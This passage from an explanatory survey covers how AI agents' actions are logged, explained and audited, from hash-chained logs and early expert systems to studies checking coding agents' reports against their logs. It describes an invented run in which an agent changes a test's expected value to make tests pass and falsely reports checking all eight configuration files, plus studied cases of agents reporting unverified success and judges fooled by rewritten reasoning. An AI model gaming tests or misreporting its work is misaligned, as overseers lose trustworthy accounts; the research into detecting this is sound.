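| New test file | wasGeneratedBy | Edit |
| Edit | wasAssociatedWith | Coding agent |
| Edit | wasInformedBy | Model call |
| Model call | used | Prompt |

A person can follow the links from the new test file back to the edit, the model call and the full text the model received. Souza and colleagues' system is meant for many kinds of automated work. Their test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where a language model helps decide how to print each layer. A bad decision can affect later layers, and the links would let a researcher trace a defect back to it.

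These links are weaker than SHRDLU's, which connected each action to the goal behind it. The link from a model call to its prompt shows only which text was available, and the prompt may contain dozens of files that made no difference. The harness could ask the model to name a goal for each action, but the answer would be another self-report and would need to be labeled as one.

### Protecting the record from later changes

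Someone who wants to hide a mistake may edit the log. Append-only storage prevents this by letting software add entries but not change or delete them. Hash chaining makes changes detectable. It uses *hashes*, which are short values that a program calculates from data. Any change to the data almost certainly produces a different hash.

In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, each entry's hash covers the previous hash, the entry's number and its contents. For the last entries of the invented run, with H as the hash function, the calculation would be:

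```
hash 8  = H(hash 7, 8, contents of entry 8)
hash 9  = H(hash 8, 9, contents of entry 9)
hash 10 = H(hash 9, 10, contents of entry 10)
```

If someone rewrites entry 8 to say "Read the test file", its contents no longer match hash 8. If they recalculate hash 8, hash 9 no longer fits, so they would have to recalculate every later hash too. A person with full access to the log can do that, so the operator needs to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere that person cannot change it, such as with an outside timestamping service. An append-only log doesn't remove the need to trust its operator, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes.

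Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these protections on a log of 10,000 simulated events. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of ten positions. It missed them at the last event, which has no later hash to check it against. Sealing each batch of 100 events with a combined hash exposed those changes too. Only a copy of the hashes on a public blockchain exposed a second, internally consistent version of the log.

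A log can pass verification even if it was false or incomplete from the start. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a harness called aider, then made aider write 28 false records. Half left out a reply from the model, and half contained a sentence the model never produced. The chain verified all 28, but comparison with an outside ledger exposed every one. In a hypothetical case from Zhao and colleagues, an agent's signed log verifies and contains three emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. Other people can use that account, so it is unclear whether the agent sent the fourth.

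### Storage, privacy and secrecy

Basic logging takes little time or storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. At 512 bytes each, 100,000 events take up about 51 megabytes. Prompts and file copies can take up far more space. Dai and colleagues' ledger needed to be only 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, but it grew to 2.78 times their size because two harnesses rewrote their whole record at every step and the ledger kept each version.

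Privacy is harder because prompts and files often contain personal data or passwords. Bindschaedler and colleagues keep only hashes and basic details in the chain and encrypt the contents separately, with a different key for each event. An operator can then give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand. In *aiAuthZ*, the operator can erase old contents without making the chain fail verification. The log still proves that a decision was made and what its outcome was, but nobody can answer questions about the erased text.

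Companies also have reasons to keep a model's reasoning secret. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out of their log because it may expose private information or intellectual property, and because the model's provider may forbid customers to store it. This seems reasonable for settling disputes about which command ran, but it also removes the only written evidence of why the model proposed that command.

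### Flight recorders, tracing conventions and the law

Roboticists proposed a similar record before language-model agents existed. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, continuously storing sensor readings and relevant internal states. After an accident, investigators could use it to find out whether the robot had detected the person it hit, which a list of its movements would not show. The IEEE 7001 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems (2021) sets levels of transparency for different groups, including users and accident investigators. At one of the levels for users, a person can ask the system for a short explanation of what it has just done.

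OpenTelemetry, an open project for monitoring software, provides the closest thing to a common format for records of language-model agents. Its basic unit is the *span*, a timed record of one operation that can point to a parent span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define spans for creating an agent, calling it and running a tool. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, also requires a conversation identifier on every span so that its software can group the work of several agents in one session. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* make the list of available tools an opt-in field, and without it a reader of the record can't tell whether the agent had a safer tool to choose. Developers use these traces mainly for debugging, and Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that they offer little protection against an operator who wants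 to rewrite them.

In the European Union, Article 12 of the AI Act will require that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. This duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment postponed it. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates the amendment to July 27. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duty will now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. It would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that repairs configuration files.

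The Act also requires companies that provide or use high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. It leaves most design choices open. Zhao and colleagues note that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. More detailed standards are being developed. In September 2026, the international logging standard ISO/IEC 24970 was at the final-draft stage, and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

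## Producing an explanation from the record

Software still has to turn a log into an answer, and it can make mistakes on the way even if every entry is correct. Suppose the programmer in the invented run asks, "Why did you change the test?" A program that works from the log would take six steps:

1. Find the event. Entries 7 and 8 both involve the test file, but only entry 8 changed it.
2. Check that it happened. If the programmer asked why the agent deleted the test, the program would find no deletion and should reply that there was none, as SHRDLU did with the block it never dropped.
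3. Collect the causes. SHRDLU followed a link to the parent goal. Here the program finds only what came before the edit, such as the request, two test failures and the contents of the test file.
4. Choose the level of detail. The programmer probably wants to hear about the failed repair of handler.py, but not about the configuration files.
5. Put the answer into words.
6. Attach the supporting entries, so that the programmer can check each claim.

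The answer might be: "I changed the expected value in the test (entry 8) after my edit to handler.py left the same test failing (entries 5 and 6). The log does not contain a reason for the change." The last sentence is unsatisfying, but a more specific reason would be a guess. The methods researchers have tried since the 1970s differ mostly in how they collect the causes and in whether fixed code or a language model writes the answer.

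### Rule traces and Swartout's objection

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe developed at Stanford in the 1970s to help doctors choose antibiotics, took its explanations from its rules. One rule, simplified, concludes that an organism is probably *Bacteroides* if it is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic. To identify an organism, MYCIN worked backwards, looking for rules that could identify it and then checking their conditions one by one. If no other rule could settle a condition, it asked the doctor.

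When MYCIN asked whether the organism was anaerobic, the doctor could type WHY. The program then displayed the rule it was working on and the conditions it had already established. Typing WHY again moved up to the rule that needed the organism's identity. HOW moved down, listing the rules that had led to a conclusion. The two commands moved through a tree of rules much as SHRDLU's answers to "why" and "how" move through a tree of goals.

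Swartout (1983) objected in *XPLAIN* that explanations of this kind describe what a program did but cannot show that the action was reasonable. His example was an MIT program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at doses not far above the helpful ones. When a doctor asked why the program needed the patient's calcium level, it listed its top goal, beginning therapy, and then the steps towards that goal, which were checking sensitivities and checking sensitivity due to calcium. This answer is grounded and faithful, but it does not explain why calcium matters.

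The code contained an instruction to set a reduction factor of 0.75 if calcium was above 10, but not the reason for it. The reason is that high calcium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can be life-threatening. The programmers used this knowledge to write the instruction but did not need to include it, because the program could run without it. Swartout compares the program to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

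In 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. Some asked how it calculated a value, which a description of the code can answer. Others wanted a justification, for example of why it temporarily cut the dose. In that case, the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. Traces also contained too much detail. The program's account of a thyroid check described several changes to its internal lists, which would mean little to a doctor. The only sign of the lower dose was that a factor was now 0.67.

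His solution was to have another program, XPLAIN, write the dosing program and store its reasoning as it did so. XPLAIN starts with a set of medical facts and some general principles. One principle is that if a finding adds to a drug's dangerous effects, the dosing program should lower the dose for patients who have that finding. XPLAIN searches the facts for such findings, finds high calcium and low potassium, writes a check for each, and stores the facts that matched. When a doctor asks why the dosing program asks for the potassium level, the program can explain the danger to the heart and the reason for a lower dose. If it asks for the calcium level next, its explanation is shorter and points out the similarity to potassium.

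XPLAIN's record describes the program's design rather than its actions. Language models have no such record, because training adjusts their internal numbers without storing a reason for any of them. But the safety rules in a harness are ordinary code, so a programmer who writes a rule that blocks outgoing email could store the reason with it.

### Rerunning a remembered decision

*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, a system that explains a simulated fighter pilot's decisions by finding their causes through experiment. The simulated pilot is a program that applies thousands of rules in a typical mission. Debrief lets it describe and justify its decisions after a mission, as human pilots usually do.

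During the mission, Debrief stores each decision that its developers marked as explainable, along with everything that has changed in the pilot's information since the last stored event. Suppose a user selects the statement "I started using my weapons" and asks for the reason. Debrief then works as follows:

1. It reconstructs the information the pilot had at the time.
2. It disconnects the pilot from the flight simulator and reruns the decision, to check that the result is the same.
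3. It removes one piece of information and reruns the decision again. If the pilot now does something else, that piece mattered. Debrief repeats this for the other pieces.
4. If a piece that mattered has parts, such as the various facts about the other aircraft, Debrief tests those in the same way.

Debrief reran the weapons decision seven times with altered information. Two reruns showed that the other aircraft mattered, and five identified the relevant facts about it, including that it was hostile and that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. The reruns also showed that the pilot might otherwise have flown towards the other aircraft. SHRDLU's event memory had no information about alternatives. The user can then ask why the pilot believed that the rules allowed an attack. Debrief finds the decision that produced this belief, tests it too, and answers that the pilot had identified the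 aircraft electronically and a radar plane had confirmed that it was hostile.

Debrief therefore runs intervention tests on the program it explains and bases its reasons on more than the order of events. It also doesn't need a full trace. A typical mission produces several hundred memory entries, compared with more than 6,000 rule applications.

One weakness of this method is that Debrief stores the pilot's information only after a decision, which may already have changed it. If the rerun gives a different result, Debrief looks for a mixture of the stored state and the previous one that reproduces the decision, so the exact state it tests may never have existed. Debrief can also miss a decision that depended on the absence of something, unless the developers represent the absence explicitly, for example as "unknown".

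Removing one fact at a time would also fail if either of two facts was enough on its own. If radar and a radio message each identified the aircraft as hostile, removing either one would change nothing, so both would seem irrelevant. Johnson had US Naval Reserve pilots try the system, and they found the explanations extremely helpful for judging the simulated pilot's behaviour, but Johnson gives no figure for how often the explanations were correct.

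### Choosing how much to tell

MAX's answers about hand coordinates were grounded, but they gave the wrong amount and kind of detail. *Verbalization* (Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, 2016) defines three settings that control the detail in a mobile robot's descriptions of the routes it has taken. The examples below are invented.

| Setting | What it controls | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|---|
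| Abstraction | The vocabulary | "I moved from (12, 4) to (12, 31)" | "I went along the corridor" |
| Locality | The part of the route | The whole trip | The area around the elevator |
| Specificity | The number of details | One sentence for the whole trip | A distance and time for each stretch |

The settings are independent, so one log can produce many descriptions. Slides by Veloso (2017) list questions that a person might ask such a robot. "What happened by the elevator?" calls for a narrow locality and probably a fair amount of detail. To answer "Why are you late?", the robot needs both the right settings and a log that shows what caused the delay.

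The robot's sentences come from fixed rules, so they should be as accurate as the log and the rules. Abstraction becomes riskier when a language model chooses the words. In the invented run, a model could describe entry 5 as "edited handler.py" or, more abstractly, as "fixed the handler". But the second description adds the claim that the edit worked, which entry 6 contradicts.

### Language models that read a structured history

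Fixed rules can describe only the kinds of event that their author expected. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) instead gives a robot's history to the language model GPT-4 and asks it to explain why a task failed. The software first converts camera images, sound and the robot's state into text at three levels. The lowest level lists the objects at each moment and their states and positions. The middle level keeps the moments when something changed, and the top level keeps only the situation at the end of each subgoal.

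In one example, a robot has to boil water. For each subgoal, the software gives GPT-4 the top-level description and prompts it to judge whether the robot achieved that subgoal. The robot fills a pot and picks it up, but when it tries to put the pot on the stove at 00:44, its gripper is empty. The software then gives GPT-4 the middle-level history, which includes the sound of something dropping at 00:36, and GPT-4 generates the explanation that the robot dropped the pot on the way to the stove. If the robot had achieved every subgoal and the task had still failed, the software would have prompted GPT-4 to look for a mistake in the plan, such as turning on the wrong burner.

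Liu and colleagues tested this on 100 failures they planted in simulation and 30 failures of a real robot arm that a person controlled. Human evaluators judged whether each explanation was correct and informative. The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed, for mistakes in carrying out a plan (execution) and in the plan itself (planning).

| What GPT-4 worked from | Simulated, execution | Simulated, planning | Real, execution | Real, planning |
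|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three levels, with the subgoal check | 88.4 | 84.2 | 68.8 | 78.6 |
| Top level only | 76.7 | 71.9 | 56.3 | 71.4 |
| The history without the subgoal check | 46.5 | 61.4 | 43.8 | 71.4 |
| Its own summary of the lowest level | 55.8 | 57.9 | 37.5 | 64.3 |

The simulated results are too favorable because the software received perfect information about the objects, and the real-world results come from few cases. Still, the last row shows how much a summary can lose. In one case, a robot failed to pick up an egg because the fridge was closed. GPT-4's summary included the empty gripper but omitted the closed fridge, so its explanation missed the cause. Newer models would probably omit less, but no summary can keep every detail that a later question might need.

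REFLECT explains why a task failed, which is easier to check than why a robot chose an action. For example, the closed fridge was visible to the camera, and the experimenters knew it was closed.

The REFLECT tasks were short, but *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience* (Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues, 2024) adapts the approach to histories that cover months. The history is stored as a tree with the robot's raw observations at the bottom. Above these, software groups events under the goals they served, and a goal can contain subgoals, as in SHRDLU's goal tree. A language model then groups and summarises the goals, and keeps summarising its own summaries until one covers the whole history.

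When a user asks a question, the model starts with only the top summary. It opens the branches that seem relevant and closes those that turn out not to be. If none of the summaries contains the answer, it can have a vision model examine the stored images. The model can therefore still find a detail that a summary left out if it opens the right branch, though a misleading summary near the top could prevent that.

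Bärmann and colleagues tested the system on simulated household tasks, combined into histories of up to 100 episodes spanning almost two months, and on more than six hours of video from people wearing cameras. The system did better than several simpler methods. Their scoring distinguishes an answer that leaves out a relevant fact from one that adds a false detail. They note that checking abstract statements against the tree is still a research problem.

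### Attaching evidence to each sentence

None of these methods guarantees that a reader can trace a sentence back to the entry it is based on. Several systems from 2026 provide that link. Some make the model produce it as it writes, and others have a second model add it later.

In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that answers questions about images with the help of tools for reading text, searching the web and calculating. With each sentence of its answer, the model identifies the tool call the sentence is based on, the relevant part of the result, and whether the sentence quotes, condenses or draws an inference from that result. A checker then verifies that the tool call exists, that the cited evidence comes from its result, and that the evidence supports the sentence in the stated way.

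These checks enter into the reward that the model receives during training:

```
reward = answer correct × all citations valid × (a + b × calls cited / calls made)
```

The first two terms are each 0 or 1, while a and b are constants. If the model makes four tool calls and its valid citations cover three of them, the fraction is 0.75. A single invalid citation reduces the reward to zero, even if the answer is right.

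On 2,550 test questions, training with this reward raised the score for traceable citations from 77.5 to 93.6 percent and the share of correct answers from 73.6 to 78.2 percent. The model made 3,486 tool calls, compared with 4,949 for a version that had learned to use tools without citing them. When Yu and colleagues removed the term for valid citations from the reward, the traceability score fell only to 91.7 percent, but it fell to 87.3 percent when they instead removed the term for the share of calls cited. The second drop was probably larger because unnecessary calls give the model more irrelevant results to cite.

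Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, leave the working agent as it is. Ordinary code copies its messages, tool calls and results, and a second model arranges them in a graph. Links in the graph show which files an action used or produced, which test checked a change, and which evidence supports a claim. For the invented run, such a graph could include these links:

| From | Link | To |
|---|---|---|
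| Entry 8, edit to the test | produces | New version of the test file |
| New version of the test file | checked by | Entry 9, test run |
| Entry 9, test run | supports | "All tests pass" |

A programmer who followed the links back from the claim would first find a real test run, and then the altered test that made the run pass.

In one of the two sessions that Kim and colleagues present, a coding agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library, and tested it. After the tests passed, the agent looked up how similar functions handle missing data, added a safeguard and wrote another test. Its final report mentions one passing run, while the graph shows which test covered which behaviour. Kim and colleagues give no accuracy figures. They warn that the second model's choices can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the original records visible beside the graph.

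Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, measured how well a model can pick out evidence afterwards. They studied 96 tasks in which agents had looked things up on websites. Agents took about 12 steps per task on average, but only about three mattered for checking the answer. Two researchers marked the web pages that counted as evidence. GPT-5.4 found 86 percent of those pages, and 80 percent of the pages it selected were ones the researchers had marked.

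What a link should point to depends on the claim. A claim about an action can point to the tool call that carried it out, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich argue that a claim about an outcome, such as "the bug is fixed", has to point to the action that verified it. Outcome claims made up 32 percent of the claims in their data, and in the cases they checked by hand, the verifying action was often missing. They suggest that software mark such claims for the reader. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, a 2026 proposal, goes further and would have a research agent store each scientific claim with its evidence and a record of any checks. Without such links, an auditor first has to work out which entries each claim refers to.

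### When the cited entry does not support the sentence

A model can misstate an entry even when it is given the correct text. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 extract the passages and page settings that supported each answer, and 86 of the 532 extracts were invalid. Some were irrelevant, and others did not appear on the page because GPT-5.4 had mistaken its own reasoning for page content. Software can catch an invented quotation by searching for it in the stored page, but an inaccurate paraphrase is harder to detect.

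A citation can also point to a real entry that doesn't support the sentence. The agent in the invented run could cite entries 2, 3 and 4 for "I checked all eight configuration files". Those entries show it reading configuration files, but not all eight. A program that checked only whether the entries exist would still accept the citation.

Another language model often judges whether a log entry supports a sentence, and it may accept too many. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36 percent of them, while a model found support for 67 percent. Yu and colleagues also use a language model to judge citations, so their traceability score depends partly on how strict that judge is. Their task has short answers and clearly separated tool results, so the judge's error could be much smaller.

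Readers do not reliably catch the remaining mistakes. Zhang and colleagues gave 14 people eight answers from web agents, half of them wrong, and asked them to submit the correct answer. For half the tasks, participants saw evidence pages with the relevant parts highlighted, and for the rest they had ordinary source links. When they reached the correct answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with the evidence pages and 168 without. Their confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 on a seven-point scale. But when the agent was wrong, they submitted the correct answer in 68 percent of cases with the evidence pages and 61 percent without, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Some participants checked only whether the agent had taken the steps they expected, not whether those steps were right.

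Missing evidence is easier to notice. One agent, asked to find the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum in Philadelphia, answered from its model's training rather than from any web page. The display would have no evidence pages to show, which would warn the user that the answer needs checking.

Developers can reduce misstatements by having ordinary code write the parts of a report that it can copy or count. In the invented run, the harness could add the line "Configuration files opened: 3 of 8" and list every changed file, and the model could write the rest. The model might still write that it checked all eight, but the correct number would appear beside that claim.

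Yu and colleagues acknowledge that even a citation that supports its sentence does not show that the model used the evidence. They tested for this indirectly when preparing their training examples, by removing each piece of cited evidence in turn and discarding the example if the answer and its citations stayed the same. They did not use this test to check the finished model's answers. If the coding agent explained entry 8 with "the expected value was out of date" and cited entry 7, the citation would show that the agent had read the value before changing it, but not that the value was out of date or that this was why the agent made the edit.

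## Checking the claims in an agent's report against its log

Few agents' reports come with links to the log, so a person who wants to check one has to find the relevant entries afterwards. The audit has five steps:

1. Split the report into claims, each of which could be true or false on its own.
2. Label each claim as an action, an outcome or a non-action (a statement that the agent did not do something).
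3. Search the log for the file or command that the claim names.
4. Give the claims that this search cannot settle to a judge, who may be a person or a language model, along with the log.
5. Count the claims that the log supports, the claims that it contradicts, and the log entries that no claim refers to.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich automated all five steps. Fixed rules produced 45 percent of their verdicts, and a language model produced nearly all the rest.

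### Scoring the invented run

The coding agent's report contains three claims:

| Claim | Type | Matching entry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I checked all eight configuration files" | Action | None, since the agent opened only three | Contradicted |
| "Fixed the handler" | Action | 5, edit to handler.py | Supported |
| "All tests pass" | Outcome | 9, test run | Supported |

One claim conflicts with the log. The other two each match one entry, so the report covers two of the ten entries, and omission is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

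These scores are too favorable to the report. An auditor who split "fixed the handler" into a claim about the edit and a claim about the repair would find a second contradiction, in entry 6.

The omission score also doesn't show which entries are missing. It would fall to 0.7 whether the report added a mention of the edit to the test (entry 8) or of the agent's last look at its changes (entry 10). An average over thousands of runs would hide this difference.

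### Outcomes and things not done

An outcome claim has to be matched to the right check. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's rules match a file or command to the first entry that contains its name. That works for counting which actions a report mentions, but in the invented log it would match a claim about the test results to entry 1, the first test run, which failed. For an outcome claim, an auditor should find the last check after the last relevant change and determine what it covered.

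Yang and colleagues describe several reports that cited real checks of the wrong thing. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on had examined an older version. Another tested a plugin's start-up with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next try. A third kept only the line of a code checker's output that gave the number of files checked, 236, and reported "All clean", although the same line can appear alongside errors. Searching the log for a matching entry would not catch these errors, because each claim has one. Yang and colleagues therefore want agents to state, with each claim about an outcome, the version it concerns, the conditions of the check and anything still unchecked.

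A single log entry can disprove a claim that the agent did not do something, but no single entry can prove it. If the agent had written "I did not change any tests", for example, entry 8 would disprove it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's rules accept such a claim if no entry involves the named file, which is safe only if the log is complete. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes software that issues exactly one signed receipt for every tool call, so a missing receipt means the agent made no such call. Even a complete list of calls can mislead, because a command that reformats a whole folder may change a test without naming it. Comparing copies of the file from before and after the run is more reliable.

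### How much of the work reports mention

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich took their 5,851 sessions, with 355,942 tool calls, from SWE-chat, a public collection that developers recorded while using coding agents in their own projects. About 83 percent of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A session can leave three records: the plan the agent stated, the log and the final report. The researchers turned each record into a sequence of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then calculated three measures, where P, L and R are the sequences for the plan, log and report, and bars give a sequence's length:

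```
divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|
omission   = 1 − (log entries that a claim matches) / |L|
repair     = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|
```

LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It never runs the tests but reports all three steps. The log contains two of the three planned steps, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The plan contains every step in the report and the log contains two thirds of them, so repair is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. A positive repair value means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

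Mean omission was 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions that had both a log and a usable report, so the average report referred to about one action in eleven. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave each report, without the log, to a language model and asked it to list the types of action the report implied. They scored the list with F1, which combines the share of listed actions that were correct and the share of logged actions that the list included. The mean F1 was 0.202, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log.

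Both figures depend heavily on length. A claim can match only one entry, so "I read all eight configuration files" would count as one action even if it were true. In a session with the median 59 actions and four claims, omission could not fall below 0.93, however good the report was. A perfectly accurate list of four actions out of 59 would have an F1 of only 0.13. The averages therefore reflect the reports' brevity more than their honesty. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, after allowing for session length and the numbers of actions and claims.

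### Reports that drift towards the plan

The repair measure tests an argument from Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), which objected to the view, then common in AI research, that people act by carrying out plans. In one of the book's examples, a European navigator charts a course in advance and tries to stay on it, while a navigator from the Pacific islands of Truk sets off towards an island and responds to the wind, waves and stars along the way. The Trukese navigator can point to the destination at any time but cannot describe the course.

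Suchman argues that all action is really like the second navigator's. A plan helps people decide what to do, but it is too vague to determine each step. When they describe what they did afterwards, they leave out the improvisation and give "an account of the action as in accord with the plan". SHRDLU was an exception, because its goals called its movements. A coding agent's written plan doesn't control its tool calls in this way.

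Agents often departed from their plans. Mean divergence was 0.357 in the 2,646 sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could extract a plan, and agents never carried out about 28 percent of the planned steps. Divergence did not predict whether the developer later changed the code, so it was not a sign of bad work.

Reports did not generally favor the plan. Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, median repair was zero, and 39 percent of sessions had positive repair. But repair rose with divergence. On the fitted line, repair was 0.77 higher when the log contained none of the plan than when it contained all of it. The difference was still 0.73 after the researchers adjusted for the lengths of the three records.

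Suchman's argument would predict this. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that training may favor coherent stories, or that models may build their summaries around the plan. They do not conclude that agents intend to hide anything.

The measure is also crude, because it compares types of action and ignores which files they involved. Suppose the agent in the invented run had planned to read the configuration files, edit the handler and run the tests. The log contains a read, a write and a test run in that order, and so does the report. Divergence and repair would both be zero, although the agent skipped five files and rewrote a test. Part of the correlation may also come from how the two scores are calculated. A log with only one type of action matches few of the steps in any varied plan. It also matches few of the claims in a report if the software has mislabeled them, so divergence and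 repair would rise together even if the plan had no influence on the report.

### A judge that was too lenient

None of these measures shows how many claims were false. The software's verdicts suggested that the log did not support 35.3 percent of claims. Before relying on that figure, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a person judge 99 of the claims the model had judged, without seeing its verdicts.

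| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Person: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Person: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

Of the 99 claims, the model credited 66 and the person 36. They agreed on 55, but two judges who credited claims at random at those rates would agree on about 45. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.185. The model's errors mostly favored the agent, since it credited 37 claims that the person rejected and rejected seven that the person credited.

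The researchers therefore drew no conclusion about how often agents make false claims. Without the hand check, they could easily have published a believable but badly wrong figure. They kept the omission figure because a lenient judge matches too many entries, which can only make reports look more complete than they are.

The human verdicts are also open to question. In an earlier round that allowed "partial" as an answer, 77 percent of the judgments on the same claims were "partial". When the only choices were supported and unsupported, the verdicts must have depended a good deal on how strictly the person treated partly true claims.

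Other researchers have found the same leniency on different kinds of tasks. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether agents have completed tasks on a computer, and every judge's most common error was accepting an incomplete task. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), judges of feedback on students' programs recognized more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback.

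Confident wording may be part of the reason. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents that told customers a task was done when the database showed otherwise. Five judge models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, tried to tell these false successes from real ones. The best result was 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to treat phrases such as "successfully updated" as evidence of success, whether or not anything had changed.

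### Making the verdicts more reliable

The simplest improvement is to use a model as the judge for fewer claims. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system in which ordinary code checks whether a tool call occurred, which of two events came first, whether a file exists and whether a stored value matches the expected one. A model is still needed for claims that such checks can't settle, such as "I simplified the error handling".

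A judge should also see as little of the agent's own account as possible. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote agents' reasoning and left their actions unchanged. One agent had selected March 31 instead of March 30, and the judge correctly marked the task as failed. After the reasoning was changed to repeat that the agent had selected March 30, the judge accepted the work. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* guards against this by giving the judge only the claim and the evidence cited for it. But hiding the agent's account may not be enough. When Advani removed the agent's closing message, the best judge improved only from 0.58 to 0.64.

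*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that a vote among several judges adds little information when the judges are copies of the same model, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes.

Newer models with more specific instructions do much better. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 409 work reports and the records that preceded them, and compared its findings with their own labels for 2,356 claims. It found 60 percent of the unfaithful claims when simply asked to look for them, and 87 percent when told to check for the kinds of false claim the researchers had seen in earlier sessions. The share of flagged claims that the researchers had labeled unfaithful also rose, from 79 to 91 percent.

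In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but the code had a "Load more" button instead. The simple request missed this error, but the guided check caught it. The guided check could also be too strict. It rejected a claim that an installation command had created a file because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards, even though that command normally creates it.

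These results show that model judges do not always fail as they did in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study. The two studies used different models and gave them different material, so we cannot tell which change helped most. Yang and colleagues devised both the guided check and the labels, and they acknowledge that the two may share errors.

Hand-labeled claims can show how reliable a judge is, and sometimes correct its total. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula:

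```
corrected share = (judge's share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
```

Here the judge's share is the proportion of claims it accepts. Sensitivity is the proportion of supported claims it accepts, and specificity is the proportion of unsupported claims it rejects. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sample, sensitivity is 29/36 = 0.81 and specificity is 26/63 = 0.41. The sample was not a simple random one, so the calculation below is only an illustration.

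If this judge accepted 60 percent of a new set of claims, the formula would give a corrected share of 6 percent; if it accepted 70 percent, the formula would give 52 percent. The judge is so close to guessing that a small change in the share it accepts changes the estimate a lot. Even with an unlimited number of judged claims, the 99 hand labels would leave a margin of error of about 40 percentage points either way. With the accuracy that Yang and colleagues report for their guided check, a ten-point change in the share accepted would change the estimate by only about 12 points. A hand-labeled sample can therefore correct the total from a fairly good judge, but with a poor one it mainly shows that the total is unreliable.

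### Which omissions matter

A summary has to leave most things out, so a better test than the omission score is whether knowing the missing fact would change what a reader does, such as leading them to reject the work or ask for another check.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come close to measuring this in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*. They had agents work on 37 real software faults and used a language model to write 4,799 questions about what had happened. A model that read only the agents' reports answered 52 percent correctly, while one that read the full record answered 93 percent correctly. The gap was nearly as large (55 percent against 91) on questions that two models both rated as relevant to a supervisor's decisions, though one of those models had also written and answered the questions.

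One agent working on Django, a tool for building websites, had found that its change could cause a server error for certain kinds of user account. A person who changed their password and then opened the site on another device could get the error instead of being logged out. The agent's progress reports did not explain this risk, so a supervisor who read only those reports would have had no reason to ask about it.

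Length explains only part of the gap. When Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite the reports from the full record at about the same length, the share of correct answers rose from 67 to 75 percent in the sessions they compared. Two people who examined a sample of the missing information found that more than half of it concerned things the reports mentioned, but in too little detail to answer the question. An omission score would count many of these as covered.

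Xu and colleagues also tested whether missing facts affect decisions. A model acting as supervisor read the reports and wrote the agent's next instruction. Adding a fact that the reports had not conveyed changed the instruction 19 percentage points more often than adding one that they had conveyed. Human supervisors might react differently, and the new instructions did not always clearly use the added fact.

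For the invented run, an auditor could ask whether each of the eight unmatched entries would change the programmer's decision. The edit to the test (entry 8) almost certainly would and the second failure (entry 6) probably would, but the first test run and the final look at the changes would not. Software could do part of this automatically by always listing changed tests, failed checks and commands that cannot be undone. Listing the irreversible commands would add very little to most reports, since Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted 1,148 actions that looked irreversible, such as deleting whole folders, or about one for every five sessions.

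## How often agents misreport the work they did

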